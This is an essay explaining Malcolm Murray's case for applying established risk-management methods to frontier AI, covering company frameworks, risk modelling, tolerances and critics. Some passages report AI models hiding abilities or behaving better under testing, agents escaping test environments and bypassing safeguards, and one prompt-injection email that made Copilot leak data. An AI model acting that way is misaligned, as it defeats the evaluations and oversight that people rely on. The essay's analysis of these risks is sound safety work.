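# Malcolm Murray's case for applying established risk management to frontier AI

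## Who Malcolm Murray is and what he says AI companies are missing

Malcolm Murray, a risk management researcher, argues that the companies building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) should manage its dangers the way older high-risk industries manage theirs. Many of these companies have published policies on catastrophic risk, but Murray finds that the policies lack parts of the process that risk managers follow elsewhere. He makes some of this argument in his own essays, while much of the detailed method comes from papers he co-wrote.

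Murray came to AI after two decades in business. The Org's directory entry *Malcolm Murray* lists leadership posts at Thomson Reuters between 2002 and 2008, and at Gartner, a research and advisory company, from 2015 to 2023. TRENDS Group's profile *Malcolm Murray* gives his last title at Gartner as managing vice president and chief of research for enterprise risk management and internal audit. Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks through one process. In 2023 he became an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and in September 2024 he joined SaferAI, which supplies governments and AI companies with policy advice and risk management tools. GovAI's *Team* page for 2026 lists him as SaferAI's head of research, and Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also places him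 there in July. In an interview, Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, he recalls finishing in the top 2% in the third season of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, which earned him the title of Superforecaster. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) list him as a chapter lead in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

### How a company framework works

A company framework is a developer's published policy on managing catastrophic risks from its models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing one, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common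 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. METR is describing an idea it introduced, but it quotes the companies at length, so readers can check its summary against their words.

Most of the frameworks follow an if-then rule. The company picks a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers set safeguards. It tests its models, typically during training, before release and afterwards. If a model comes close to the threshold, the company tightens its protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and its limits on what users can get the released model to do. If it cannot put adequate protections in place, it stops the release and, in some cases, development.

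For example, one threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy that METR surveyed is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that can do this must have stronger security and deployment standards. OpenAI has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

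By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without such testing, a company may underestimate a model and conclude that it is below a threshold it has actually crossed, in which case the required safeguards are not triggered.

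The law has begun to use the same design. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and makes estimates of the risk itself optional.

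### The five steps of established risk management

Risk managers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which Murray wrote with 28 others, mentions two standards for managing risk: ISO 31000, which sets out general principles for any organisation, and ISO 14971, which applies to medical devices. Details differ between fields, but the work has five basic steps. A maker of infusion pumps, the machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein, could go through them like this.

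1. Identification. The company looks for everything about the pump that could hurt someone, including things nobody has complained about yet. One finding is that the pump can deliver too much of a drug.
2. Analysis. It works out how an overdose would come about (a nurse types an extra zero, a sensor fails), how often to expect it, and how badly it would injure the patient.
3. Setting a tolerance. It states the level of risk that the pump must not exceed. It does so before it decides whether to sell the pump, since a company that has already built a product will be tempted to find whatever risk it carries acceptable.
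4. Mitigation. It adds dose limits and alarms until the risk falls below the tolerance.
5. Governance. It lays down who may approve the pump for sale, who has the job of challenging that person, and who checks afterwards that both did their work.

Murray and his co-authors do not always use the same list of steps. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), on which Murray is the fifth of six authors, has four components instead of five. Ziosi and colleagues group the steps in another way, and call what the pump maker sets in step three "risk acceptance criteria". AI companies add to the confusion by using the term "threat models" for something close to analysis.

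The differences are mostly in wording, with one exception. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which Murray co-wrote, includes among its unsolved questions how to define acceptance criteria for frontier AI that connect to actual harms. The paper attributes some of its questions to companies applying risk management poorly, but it classifies this one as a misfit with, or challenge to, traditional risk management itself. Murray has therefore endorsed the view that the established process lacks a ready answer at some steps, which is a more modest position than "copy the older industries".

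### The map and the territory

Murray's essay *The Map and the Territory in Frontier AI Risk Management* dates from early 2026, probably late February or after, since it cites a paper that Ziosi and colleagues published on 24 February. The title alludes to the scholar Alfred Korzybski's saying that a map is not the territory. An accurate map can still mislead a traveller who assumes that its blank areas are safe. Company frameworks invite the same mistake because they cover only the dangers that a company decided to test for, and a model that passes every test could still pose others.

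Murray names three gaps in what the companies do: in identification, in risk modelling and in governance.

METR's survey suggests that companies' frameworks leave many risks unidentified. The frameworks focus mainly on three dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon each cover three areas of this kind, while Meta and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, cover two. Google DeepMind covers five, adding harmful manipulation and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Only some companies test whether a model can copy itself across servers and keep itself running. NVIDIA is unusual in listing large-scale unlawful discrimination.

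The pump maker starts by searching for possible harms, but an outsider cannot tell from a published list of three whether an AI company did the same. The company might have looked at a hundred possible harms and concluded that three deserve a threshold. Since these policies deal with catastrophes, one would expect them to leave many harms out.

Understanding the gap in risk modelling requires distinguishing a capability from a risk. Risk modelling means laying out the steps from a hazard, which is a source of possible harm, to the harm itself, and estimating how likely and how severe the outcome is. For example, a model may be good at finding flaws in software. Before this ability can hurt a hospital, a criminal group has to get hold of the model, choose the hospital as a target, find a flaw in a system the hospital uses, exploit it before anyone repairs it, and do enough damage inside the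 network to disrupt treatment.

A made-up example shows why the steps matter. Suppose criminals make 200 such attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and each successful attack does $5 million of damage. That gives an average of four successful attacks a year and an expected loss of $20 million. If the new model raises the attackers' chance of success to 3%, the expected loss rises to $30 million. But the firms that write the hospitals' software can use the model too. If they find and repair enough flaws first to bring the attackers' chance down to 1%, the expected loss falls to $10 million. The model's score on a test of hacking skill is the same in both cases, so a framework that goes straight from the score to the safeguards would lead to the same safeguards in both.

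Murray has been interested in this gap between ability and harm for a while. In May 2025 he posted an essay titled "Fermi Redux – Where is All the AI-Enabled Cybercrime?" in his newsletter, *Minimizing Uncertainty*. The title refers to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is supposed to have asked why nobody has seen intelligent life elsewhere in the universe if it is likely to be common.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, mentions AI agents that have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. An agent escaping from a test is a different route to harm from the one in the hospital example, which begins with a criminal group. An analyst who had modelled only the criminals would have missed it, however careful the estimates. The gap in risk modelling is therefore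 partly a gap in risk identification, because analysts can't estimate the probability of a path they haven't thought of.

Judging by the passages METR quotes, at least two leading companies do the first half of risk modelling, which is laying out the steps that lead to harm. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each category of danger it tracks, and its safety advisory group has to approve each one. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. It words one of its weapons thresholds in terms of additional expected harm compared with a world without generative AI, which is very close to describing a risk. But the passages contain no probability that the harm will happen and no figure for how much expected harm would be too much, so Murray's criticism holds mainly for the second half, the estimates.

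Murray's method for getting estimates draws heavily on forecasting tournaments. He told Good Judgment that he has been running Delphi studies, a method for pooling expert opinion. In his version, participants discuss the question as a group, write down their reasoning, read one another's, and then update their views. For one session, he brought in a Superforecaster to challenge the reasoning of specialists on cyber and biological risk.

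Murray had also written that prediction about AI "seems dead", but he distinguishes prediction from forecasting. People who predict announce what will happen, while forecasters start with the base rate, meaning how often events of this type have occurred before, and then ask what makes the next one more or less likely. The distinction is sensible, and forecasting probably works well enough for cybercrime, which has a long record. A catastrophe caused by AI has no such record, so forecasters have to rely mostly on experts' judgement.

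The last of the three gaps is in governance, the rules on who takes risk decisions, who challenges them and who checks them. Murray says independent review is missing. METR finds something on accountability in all twelve frameworks, but it counts a framework even if the company only states an intention to set up oversight, inside or outside the firm. OpenAI's safety advisory group, for instance, can turn down a threat model, but it is an internal body.

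There has been some movement on this since Murray wrote. *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it was embedding external evaluators to probe its models and test its safeguards. Their announced task is to test the technology, whereas reviewing a release decision means asking who approved it, on what evidence, and whether anyone with the standing to object had the chance. Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still included independent verification of safety claims in its list of ten gaps, along with the lack of any definition of acceptable risk.

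## Why methods from other industries might transfer to AI, and where they might not

An infusion pump manufacturer knows what its pump is for, builds it from parts with known failure rates and sells much the same pump for years. A company that trains a frontier model has none of these advantages, so the pump manufacturer's methods may not work for it.

In *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers, Murray grants that no other field has all four of the traits that AI risk combines. But each trait on its own is something some profession already deals with, and he proposes borrowing from those professions one at a time.

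### Four traits and four disciplines

AI risk changes quickly because a new model arrives every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others said that progress had stalled, but in December of that year OpenAI's o3 broke records in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Financial firms also face fast-changing risks and can lose millions in seconds. They give each type of risk a named owner, and the owners meet regularly to compare new threats. Murray recommends that AI companies do the same for risks such as malware and discrimination.

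AI risk is also broad. Mining companies mostly deal with simple accidents, such as a machine that malfunctions and injures a worker. AI risks range from harmful images to biological weapons, a variety closer to the mix of lawsuits, supply failures and staffing trouble that a large company faces. Murray therefore looks to enterprise risk management, his former field, and borrows its practice of having both an internal and an external audit team.

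Much of the harm would fall on people who have no connection with the developer, for example if a terrorist used a model to make a bioweapon. Economists call such harm an externality. Pollution is the standard example, so Murray turns to environmental risk assessment. Its practitioners assess health, ecological, economic and even aesthetic harm together, and they give different kinds of evidence different weights.

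That technique doesn't quite address externalities. Listing more kinds of harm makes an assessment more complete, but it gives a company no reason to spend money preventing harm that others will bear. Liability law does provide a reason, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes scholars who look to the rules for nuclear accidents, which often make the plant's operator liable and require insurance or a government indemnity. Murray's essay contains nothing comparable, perhaps because he wrote it as advice for companies in the absence of regulation.

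The remaining trait is that AI risks can involve an adversary. In many industries the danger comes from accidents or the weather, whereas some of the worst AI risks come from people who misuse a model or from AI agents that take actions nobody wanted. For these risks, Murray borrows a cybersecurity method called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which splits a risk into how good the attacker is and how good the defence is.

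Suppose a hospital expects 50 break-in attempts a year, 40 by amateurs who succeed 1% of the time and 10 by professionals who succeed 10% of the time. On average, 1.4 attempts a year will succeed. If a new model makes the amateurs as good as the professionals, the average rises to 5, even though the hospital's defences haven't changed. If the hospital then improves its defences enough to halve everyone's chances, the average falls to 2.5. Because the analyst estimates attack and defence separately, they can see which has changed and how much better defences would help. For AI, Murray wants the analysis to cover the model, the tools attached to it, its intended and unintended users, the safeguards and the paths to harm.

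In practice, users of FAIR enter a range for each quantity instead of a single number. A computer draws values from the ranges thousands of times and calculates the loss each time, which shows how likely a very bad year is. Touzet, Papadatos, Murray and six colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that users often simplify the calculation by assuming that extreme losses are rare and that the factors are independent. Suppose two hospitals each have a 2% chance of a break-in this year. If the chances are independent, the probability that both suffer one is 0.04%. If both hospitals run the same software and attackers would use the same flaw, the probability could be close to 2%, fifty times as high. Assuming independence is likely to be a serious error for AI, since a model that helps criminals attack one hospital will help them attack others.

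### Is nuclear power the wrong place to look?

Murray writes in the AI Frontiers essay that slow-changing industries, such as nuclear power, are "likely not the right place to look". In his joint papers, however, he and his coauthors do look to nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that Campos and colleagues, including Murray, adapted their framework from practices in nuclear power and aviation. Touzet and colleagues survey five industries, starting with nuclear power.

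One could reconcile the two positions by borrowing individual techniques without the rest of an industry's practice. This works for some techniques. Analysts can draw the paths from a failure to a harm for a technology that changes quickly, as long as they redraw them often, and Touzet and colleagues do ask for continual updating. A company can also state in advance how much risk is tolerable, however fast its products change. It is harder to estimate probabilities the way other industries do. Nuclear engineers take many of theirs from past records and component tests, which are useful because next year's valve will be much like this year's. An AI company that releases a new model every few months has little time to build up such a record.

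Murray's remark about nuclear power was probably too sweeping, because he judges the industry only on speed. Nuclear power has as good a claim as environmental risk assessment to be a model for assessing harm to society. Nuclear analysts estimate the chance that the reactor core is damaged, then the chance that radiation escapes, and finally the effects on public health outside the plant.

### Three objections that Murray calls strawmen

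In October 2024 Murray wrote an essay about three objections to AI risk management that he considers strawmen: that AI is a black box, that some of its risks cannot be quantified, and that loss of control is too speculative to manage. His later work answers all three.

Murray argues in the AI Frontiers essay that risk management can be transparent even when the model is a black box. This is convincing for misuse, because analysts can study criminals, hospitals and software repairs without knowing why a model produced a particular line of code. It is less convincing when the danger is the model's own behaviour, because the harm then comes from the part that nobody can inspect.

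Touzet and colleagues point to options between a precise probability and no estimate. The UK government's National Risk Register, for instance, places threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks in bands of likelihood and impact. An analyst can also give a range and say how confident they are in it. Touzet and colleagues prefer numbers where possible, since people can compare and later correct them, but they warn that people tend to give a precise-looking figure more weight than it deserves.

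Loss of control is the hardest of the three. Touzet and colleagues sketch a diagram with the loss of control over a powerful AI agent in the middle, possible causes on the left, consequences on the right, and barriers on both sides. They lay out the steps but attach no probabilities to them. *Engineering a Safer World*, whose writer worked on this kind of risk modelling at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, describes the subject as "quite slippery" and difficult to analyse. People seem able to work on the risk in a disciplined way, which is enough to answer the objection as Murray frames it, but this doesn't show that they can estimate the risk well enough to base a decision on the result.

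### Learning without accidents

Older industries became safer by learning from one accident after another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which Murray co-wrote, gives four reasons why this may not work for AI. Some harms could be global or impossible to undo, leaving no chance to learn from them. Abilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. A model might hide dangerous abilities during tests or get around the limits placed on it. And companies that expect AI to transform the world are under pressure to put speed before safety.

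Airlines and banks compete too, so competition doesn't set AI apart. Concealment is much more unusual, because an AI model may behave better when it is being tested. A faulty valve doesn't work better when an inspector is watching, and the older methods depend on test results reflecting what equipment will do in use.

The history of nuclear power offers some encouragement, because it shows that engineers can analyse an accident before they have seen it. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study estimated the likelihood and consequences of reactor accidents using fault trees and event trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine and what follows from them. Four years later, a series of equipment failures and human errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's methods were well suited to accidents of this type, which earlier methods had struggled to predict. But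 the engineers knew how a reactor works and could estimate how often its parts fail, and AI developers have no equivalent knowledge of their models.

### Probability estimates and pass-or-fail guarantees

Safety engineers use two kinds of analysis. In a probabilistic analysis, they list as many accident sequences as they can, sometimes thousands, and try to estimate realistically how likely and how harmful each one is. The result is a figure such as the annual probability of a core meltdown.

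In a deterministic analysis, engineers pick a few severe accidents and show that the design survives them under pessimistic assumptions. For a reactor, one such accident is a sudden breach of the cooling system. The engineers assume that the worst possible failure of a single safety system happens at the same time, and the emergency cooling must still prevent damage to the core. The plant either passes or fails, however unlikely the breach is. Aircraft makers must similarly show that a plane can still climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off.

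Touzet and colleagues find a mixture of the two in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Financial firms rely mainly on probabilities, but regulators also run stress tests to check whether a bank would withstand a fixed scenario, such as a severe recession. By contrast, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, certifies a submarine only on evidence that someone can verify, such as a measurement or a test, which rules out probability estimates. Submarine engineers do use probabilities for new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

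The finding is weakest for cybersecurity, where the evidence includes a system for scoring the severity of software flaws and a method for spotting unsafe interactions within a system. Neither guarantees that a system will withstand an attack. Similarly, a bank that passes a stress test can fail in a crisis that differs from the test scenario. Firm guarantees exist in nuclear power, aviation and submarines, where engineers build machines from known physical principles. In his essay, Murray recommends finance and cybersecurity because, like AI, they move fast and face adversaries, but both fields largely operate without such guarantees.

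Touzet and colleagues conclude that for some AI harms, no probability above zero is acceptable, and that developers should have to prove their systems safe against them. They concede that nobody can do this with current models. Developers train a model on data instead of designing it part by part, so they lack a blueprint of how it works. A general-purpose model has so many uses that nobody can list every accident to test against. Models sometimes find ways around rules. And a company can't stage a real loss of control to see whether its safeguards hold. Touzet and colleagues therefore want urgent research into AI systems whose safety can be proved, and into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

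The nuclear industry doesn't achieve a probability of zero. A reactor that passes its tests can survive the accidents on the list, but Three Mile Island showed that a serious accident can develop in ways the list doesn't cover. Taken literally, a rule demanding such proof today would also keep every model capable of these harms off the market.

### Critics from safety engineering and risk management

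Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical systems at the AI Now Institute, thinks AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this "safety revisionism". One of their examples is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers need a threshold before they can use a safety case to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West say Google DeepMind's framework reverses this order by using a safety case to arrive at a target. The meaning of "red-teaming" has also changed, from staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, as in cybersecurity, to probing an AI model for harmful outputs.

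On a scale that safety engineers commonly use, equipment at the strictest level may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI developers propose to show that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't say what counts as one or how unlikely it must be.

Murray agrees with much of this. He also complains that AI companies have relabelled risk assessment as "red-teaming" and "evaluations", though he calls this "confusing, but not a serious problem". Khlaaf and Myers West consider it serious because an official may take a familiar term to mean that a company has met a familiar standard, and approve a system on that basis. This danger is most plausible in military AI, their subject, because defence officials know these terms from the older standards.

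Another of Khlaaf and Myers West's objections applies to Murray's own work. They argue that nobody can assess a system's safety in general, only in a given use, just as aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. Touzet and colleagues partly address this by analysing specific scenarios, but they accept that they can't cover every scenario for a general-purpose model and that analysts have to prioritise. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss "existential" risks as speculative, which Murray would not. Both sides agree that technologists shouldn't decide how much risk society accepts, and Touzet and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers.

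In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, while official or third-party inspectors check that companies comply. Flying became safe with both good methods and strict inspectors, so an AI company that adopts only the methods can't assume it will get the same results.

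Astrid Yee-Sobraques, a senior risk executive from Murray's old profession, criticizes the analogy. In *The Infinite Surface*, an article for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, Yee-Sobraques (2026) argues that ERM assumes every crisis has a traceable entry point, while AI creates more entry points than anyone can list. She describes five incidents with no entry point in common. In one, an employee in Hong Kong sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. In another, an email with hidden instructions was enough to make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. She recommends that companies stop trying to predict the next entry point and instead measure how many seconds they take to contain an attack.

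She uses the theft from Bybit inconsistently, both as an example of a traceable crisis and as one of five incidents meant to show traceability failing. She also writes mainly for organisations that use AI, and rapid containment would do little against a harm that can't be undone, such as the release of a pathogen. But her point about lists is sound, and it resembles what Touzet and colleagues say about accidents nobody can list. It is a weaker objection to Murray's use of ERM, because the technique he takes from it is the double audit, and auditors can check a company's controls without knowing where the next attack will come from.

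### What happened to the banks in 2008

Finance and enterprise risk management are two of Murray's four models, and large banks already had established risk management functions when the financial crisis began. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that people had caused it, not "computer models gone haywire". According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the commission's majority report named "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" at many major institutions as a key cause.

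In *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of regulators from seven countries, found that some boards had failed to set an acceptable level of risk or to keep to it. Pay schemes worked against the firms' own controls, and risk takers had more status and influence than the people meant to check them. The regulators also asked twenty large firms to grade themselves against published recommendations. The firms generally reported full or partial compliance with most of them, but the regulators judged these grades too positive.

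This partly supports Murray, who says governance is one of the things AI companies lack. But it also suggests his remedy could fail. An AI company could appoint risk owners, convene committees and hire auditors, and its executives could still overrule them when a competitor is about to release a better model.

The accounting scholar Michael Power thinks the fault lay partly in ERM itself. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), he argues that ERM relied on an impoverished idea of how much risk a firm should accept, and that it followed the "logic of the audit trail" when it should have addressed how firms depend on one another. At worst, he writes, the security it provides is illusory. If he is right, adding auditors could improve an AI company's paperwork without making its models safer.

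A single disaster is weak evidence of whether the risk managers did their job. Stulz (2008), in *Risk Management Failures*, imagines a fund with a 99% chance of gaining 25% in a year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. Its expected return is 24.05%, which makes it an excellent bet. If the chance of the big loss is really 25%, the expected return is only 1.25%. When the fund loses 70%, nobody can tell from that one loss whether the managers estimated the risk correctly and were unlucky or badly underestimated it. The same would be true of an AI catastrophe, and a run of years without one would be almost as uninformative.

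Like AI companies, the banks also faced a risk for which no one had historical data. House prices had never before fallen while investors held large amounts of securities backed by risky mortgages. Stulz observes that risk managers in this position have to rely on judgement, which colleagues can easily dispute, and that the outcome depends more on the firm's culture than on its models. He advises firms to work through scenarios for any credible threat of a crisis, even one they consider extremely unlikely.

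## From identifying a risk to setting a tolerance and choosing safeguards

Stulz's advice to work through any credible scenario leaves open how a company finds the scenarios and what it does with them afterwards. Campos and colleagues describe a procedure for AI companies that runs from searching for risks to choosing safeguards. They admit that it depends on numbers nobody can yet estimate well.

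### Finding the risks

A company starts with published lists of known risks, such as the AI Risk Repository. Campos and colleagues would let it drop a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would require it to write down why. An outsider could use this record to check whether a company whose framework covers three risks had considered many others.

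Lists can't contain dangers that nobody has noticed, so the company also needs open-ended red teaming, which means probing a model for dangers without limiting the search to preset categories. Campos and colleagues want both staff and outsiders to do this, and they want companies to promise not to suppress what the outsiders find. In their example, analysts might assume that a model can help with biological weapons only by using what it learned in training. Red teaming could then reveal that the model can read very long documents, which lets a user supply the missing knowledge along with the question. Biological weapons were already on the list, but the company now has to redo its analysis of that risk.

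Red teamers will probably find many oddities, most of them minor, so the company sorts them in stages and looks more closely at those that remain. Early on it can use a fishbone diagram, which puts the event at the fish's head and groups the possible causes along the bones. If a model gave out a dangerous recipe, the causes might be grouped under its training data, its filters and the tools connected to it. But an open-ended search has no natural stopping point, and finding nothing may only mean the testers ran out of time.

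### Tracing the path to harm

For risk modelling, Campos and colleagues recommend two diagrams that nuclear and aviation engineers use together. One of them, the event tree, starts with a single event, such as a criminal stealing a hospital employee's password, and branches forward at each point where a defence could hold or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of the outcome at its end.

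A fault tree starts with the harm, such as a hospital cancelling operations, and works backwards to the causes that could produce it. It shows which causes have to occur together and which are enough on their own.

Suppose attackers can get into the hospital's network through a phishing email, which works 10% of the time, or through an outdated server, which works 20% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 28% (10% plus 20%, minus the 2% chance that both do). The attackers must then evade the hospital's monitoring, which they manage half the time, so their overall chance of success is 14%. An AI model that tripled the success rate of phishing emails would raise this to 22%. A model that always evaded the monitoring would raise it to 28%, so the hospital should worry more about its monitoring.

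Deciding how finely to divide the steps takes judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that small steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most. But a detailed chain covers only some ways to attack. An expert who answers a broader question, such as whether a hostile state would get into the network at all, can allow for routes the chain leaves out.

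### How much risk is too much?

Campos and colleagues use aviation as their model for setting a risk tolerance, the limit that the pump maker set in its third step. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely happen less than once per billion flight hours. An airline with 1,000 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 333 years to fly a billion hours.

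Campos and colleagues illustrate a risk tolerance for AI with at most a 10% chance per year that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This would be a very loose limit, because it implies a 65% chance of at least one such event in a decade. It is also vague, since a brief fault at a water plant and a month-long regional blackout both count as damage. Campos and colleagues accept descriptions like this for now because severity is hard to quantify. In the long run, they want tolerances to state both probability and severity in numbers, such as a maximum chance per year of a given amount of economic damage.

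Murray and his co-authors think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as in aviation. No regulator had done so for AI when they wrote in February 2025, and they found no developer that had stated a tolerance of this kind. They therefore ask companies to set one in the meantime. They argue that a company that chooses its safeguards has already decided how much risk to accept, but outsiders can't see what it decided. They also want companies to consult the public and justify any large departure from other industries' norms.

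This is a reasonable stopgap with two weaknesses. First, a company that writes its own limit can choose one that its next model will meet. Second, Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, and no single company controls that total. If ten companies each allow themselves a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6% a year. A regulator could divide a total of 1% among the companies, which they can't do by acting separately.

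### Turning the tolerance into thresholds

A company can't directly measure the yearly probability of a disaster, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into two indicators that it can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measure of how well safeguards work, such as the number of times per month that users get around them. The company sets a threshold for each and links the two with the same kind of if-then rule that most company frameworks use.

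Choosing any two of the tolerance and the two thresholds determines the third. According to Campos and colleagues, few safeguards exist in practice against the gravest risks, and companies can mainly vary how capable their models are. A company with a strict tolerance and weak safeguards would have to limit its models' capabilities.

In their fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the company must maintain security level 3 to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. The security level rates how well a company protects its model's weights from theft.

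Models have already passed 60% on Cybench. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20% in early 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 60% later that year. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports that the model solved every Cybench challenge the company ran. *CT0* (2026), which uses 33 of the challenges and allows three attempts at each, shows the best systems rising from under 20% to above 80% in two years.

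Once models get everything right on a test, their scores can no longer show that a new model is more dangerous than the last. Murray and colleagues therefore require in their methodology that the best models still score well below the maximum on any test that serves as a KRI. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a harder test that the testing lab Irregular released in June, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests in which defenders fight back. But 60% on a harder test indicates a different level of capability from 60% on Cybench, so each replacement test requires new thresholds.

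Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals use a model in 20 independent attacks a year, and that each has a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster if the company has no safeguards. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.996^20, or 92.3%, which leaves a 7.7% chance of at least one disaster a year. To meet a tolerance of 1%, the company's safeguards must cut the chance per attack to about 0.05%, which means stopping about 87% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

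If a new model doubles the chance per attack to 0.8%, the safeguards must stop about 94% of attacks. A company that kept its old safeguards would have a yearly risk of about 2%, twice its tolerance. The table also shows a looser tolerance for comparison.

| Yearly tolerance | Share to stop at 0.4% per attack | Share to stop at 0.8% per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 94% |
| 5% | 36% | 68% |

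The KCI has to measure how well a safeguard stops attacks, not just single requests. A filter that blocks 87% of harmful requests in a test stops fewer than 87% of attacks, because a blocked attacker can rephrase the request and try again. If each try has an independent 13% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries ten times has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Choosing safeguards, and when to pause

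Campos and colleagues divide safeguards into containment, deployment measures and assurance processes, each with its own KCIs.

Containment controls who can access the model. It includes isolating the computers that store the weights, allowing only approved software to run on them, and watching for disloyal employees. If the model acts on its own, containment also means keeping it confined. The KCI can be a security level that outside auditors confirm.

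Deployment measures limit what people can do with a released model and how often it causes accidents. Companies can filter requests and answers, train the model to refuse, and check customers' identities. The fictional Cybench example has only a security level, which would not stop a criminal with an ordinary account from misusing the model, so a company would also need a deployment KCI.

Assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model capable of causing harm won't do so. They become necessary once a model is too capable for tests to show that it is harmless. Campos and colleagues mention mathematical verification, which is related to the firm guarantees that Touzet and colleagues want, and methods for looking inside a model to detect deception. A KCI might be the share of the model's components that researchers can explain. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody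 had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for a large language model.

A company that can't reach a required KCI has to pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues soften this rule for assurance processes, where it would matter most. These processes don't exist yet, so companies need only a credible plan to develop them. But a plan doesn't lower the risk of the model a company already has. If the rule were applied consistently, companies would have to stop work on any model dangerous enough to need assurance until someone invented a process that works.

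Campos and colleagues want companies to do most of this work before the final training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the finished model. Some safeguards, especially containment, take a long time to build. A company that starts early also makes these decisions before it has a release date to meet, when it is easier to be strict. It can use scaling laws, which predict how performance grows with computing power, to estimate which thresholds the model will cross and prepare the safeguards in time.

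The main tasks left for the training period are measuring the KRIs and doing open-ended red teaming. The company has to repeat the measurements during training, partly because a loss of control could happen before release, and again afterwards, because new tools and better prompting can make a finished model more capable. Each time, the testers need to try as hard as a real attacker would.

### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

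The most serious objection to this procedure is that current methods can't rigorously show its central step, that meeting a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. Campos and colleagues concede this. They also say that choosing the thresholds requires a detailed understanding of how AI would cause harm in the real world, which the field lacks. In the invented example, if the true chance per attack is 1.2% instead of 0.4%, a company that stops 87% of attacks believes it has met its 1% limit when its yearly risk is 3%.

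The case for using numerical estimates anyway is that people can find out when the estimates are wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cybercrime. If the yearly figures then show no change, analysts know they have to revise the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This kind of check works for crimes that happen often but not for rare catastrophes, as in Stulz's example of the fund.

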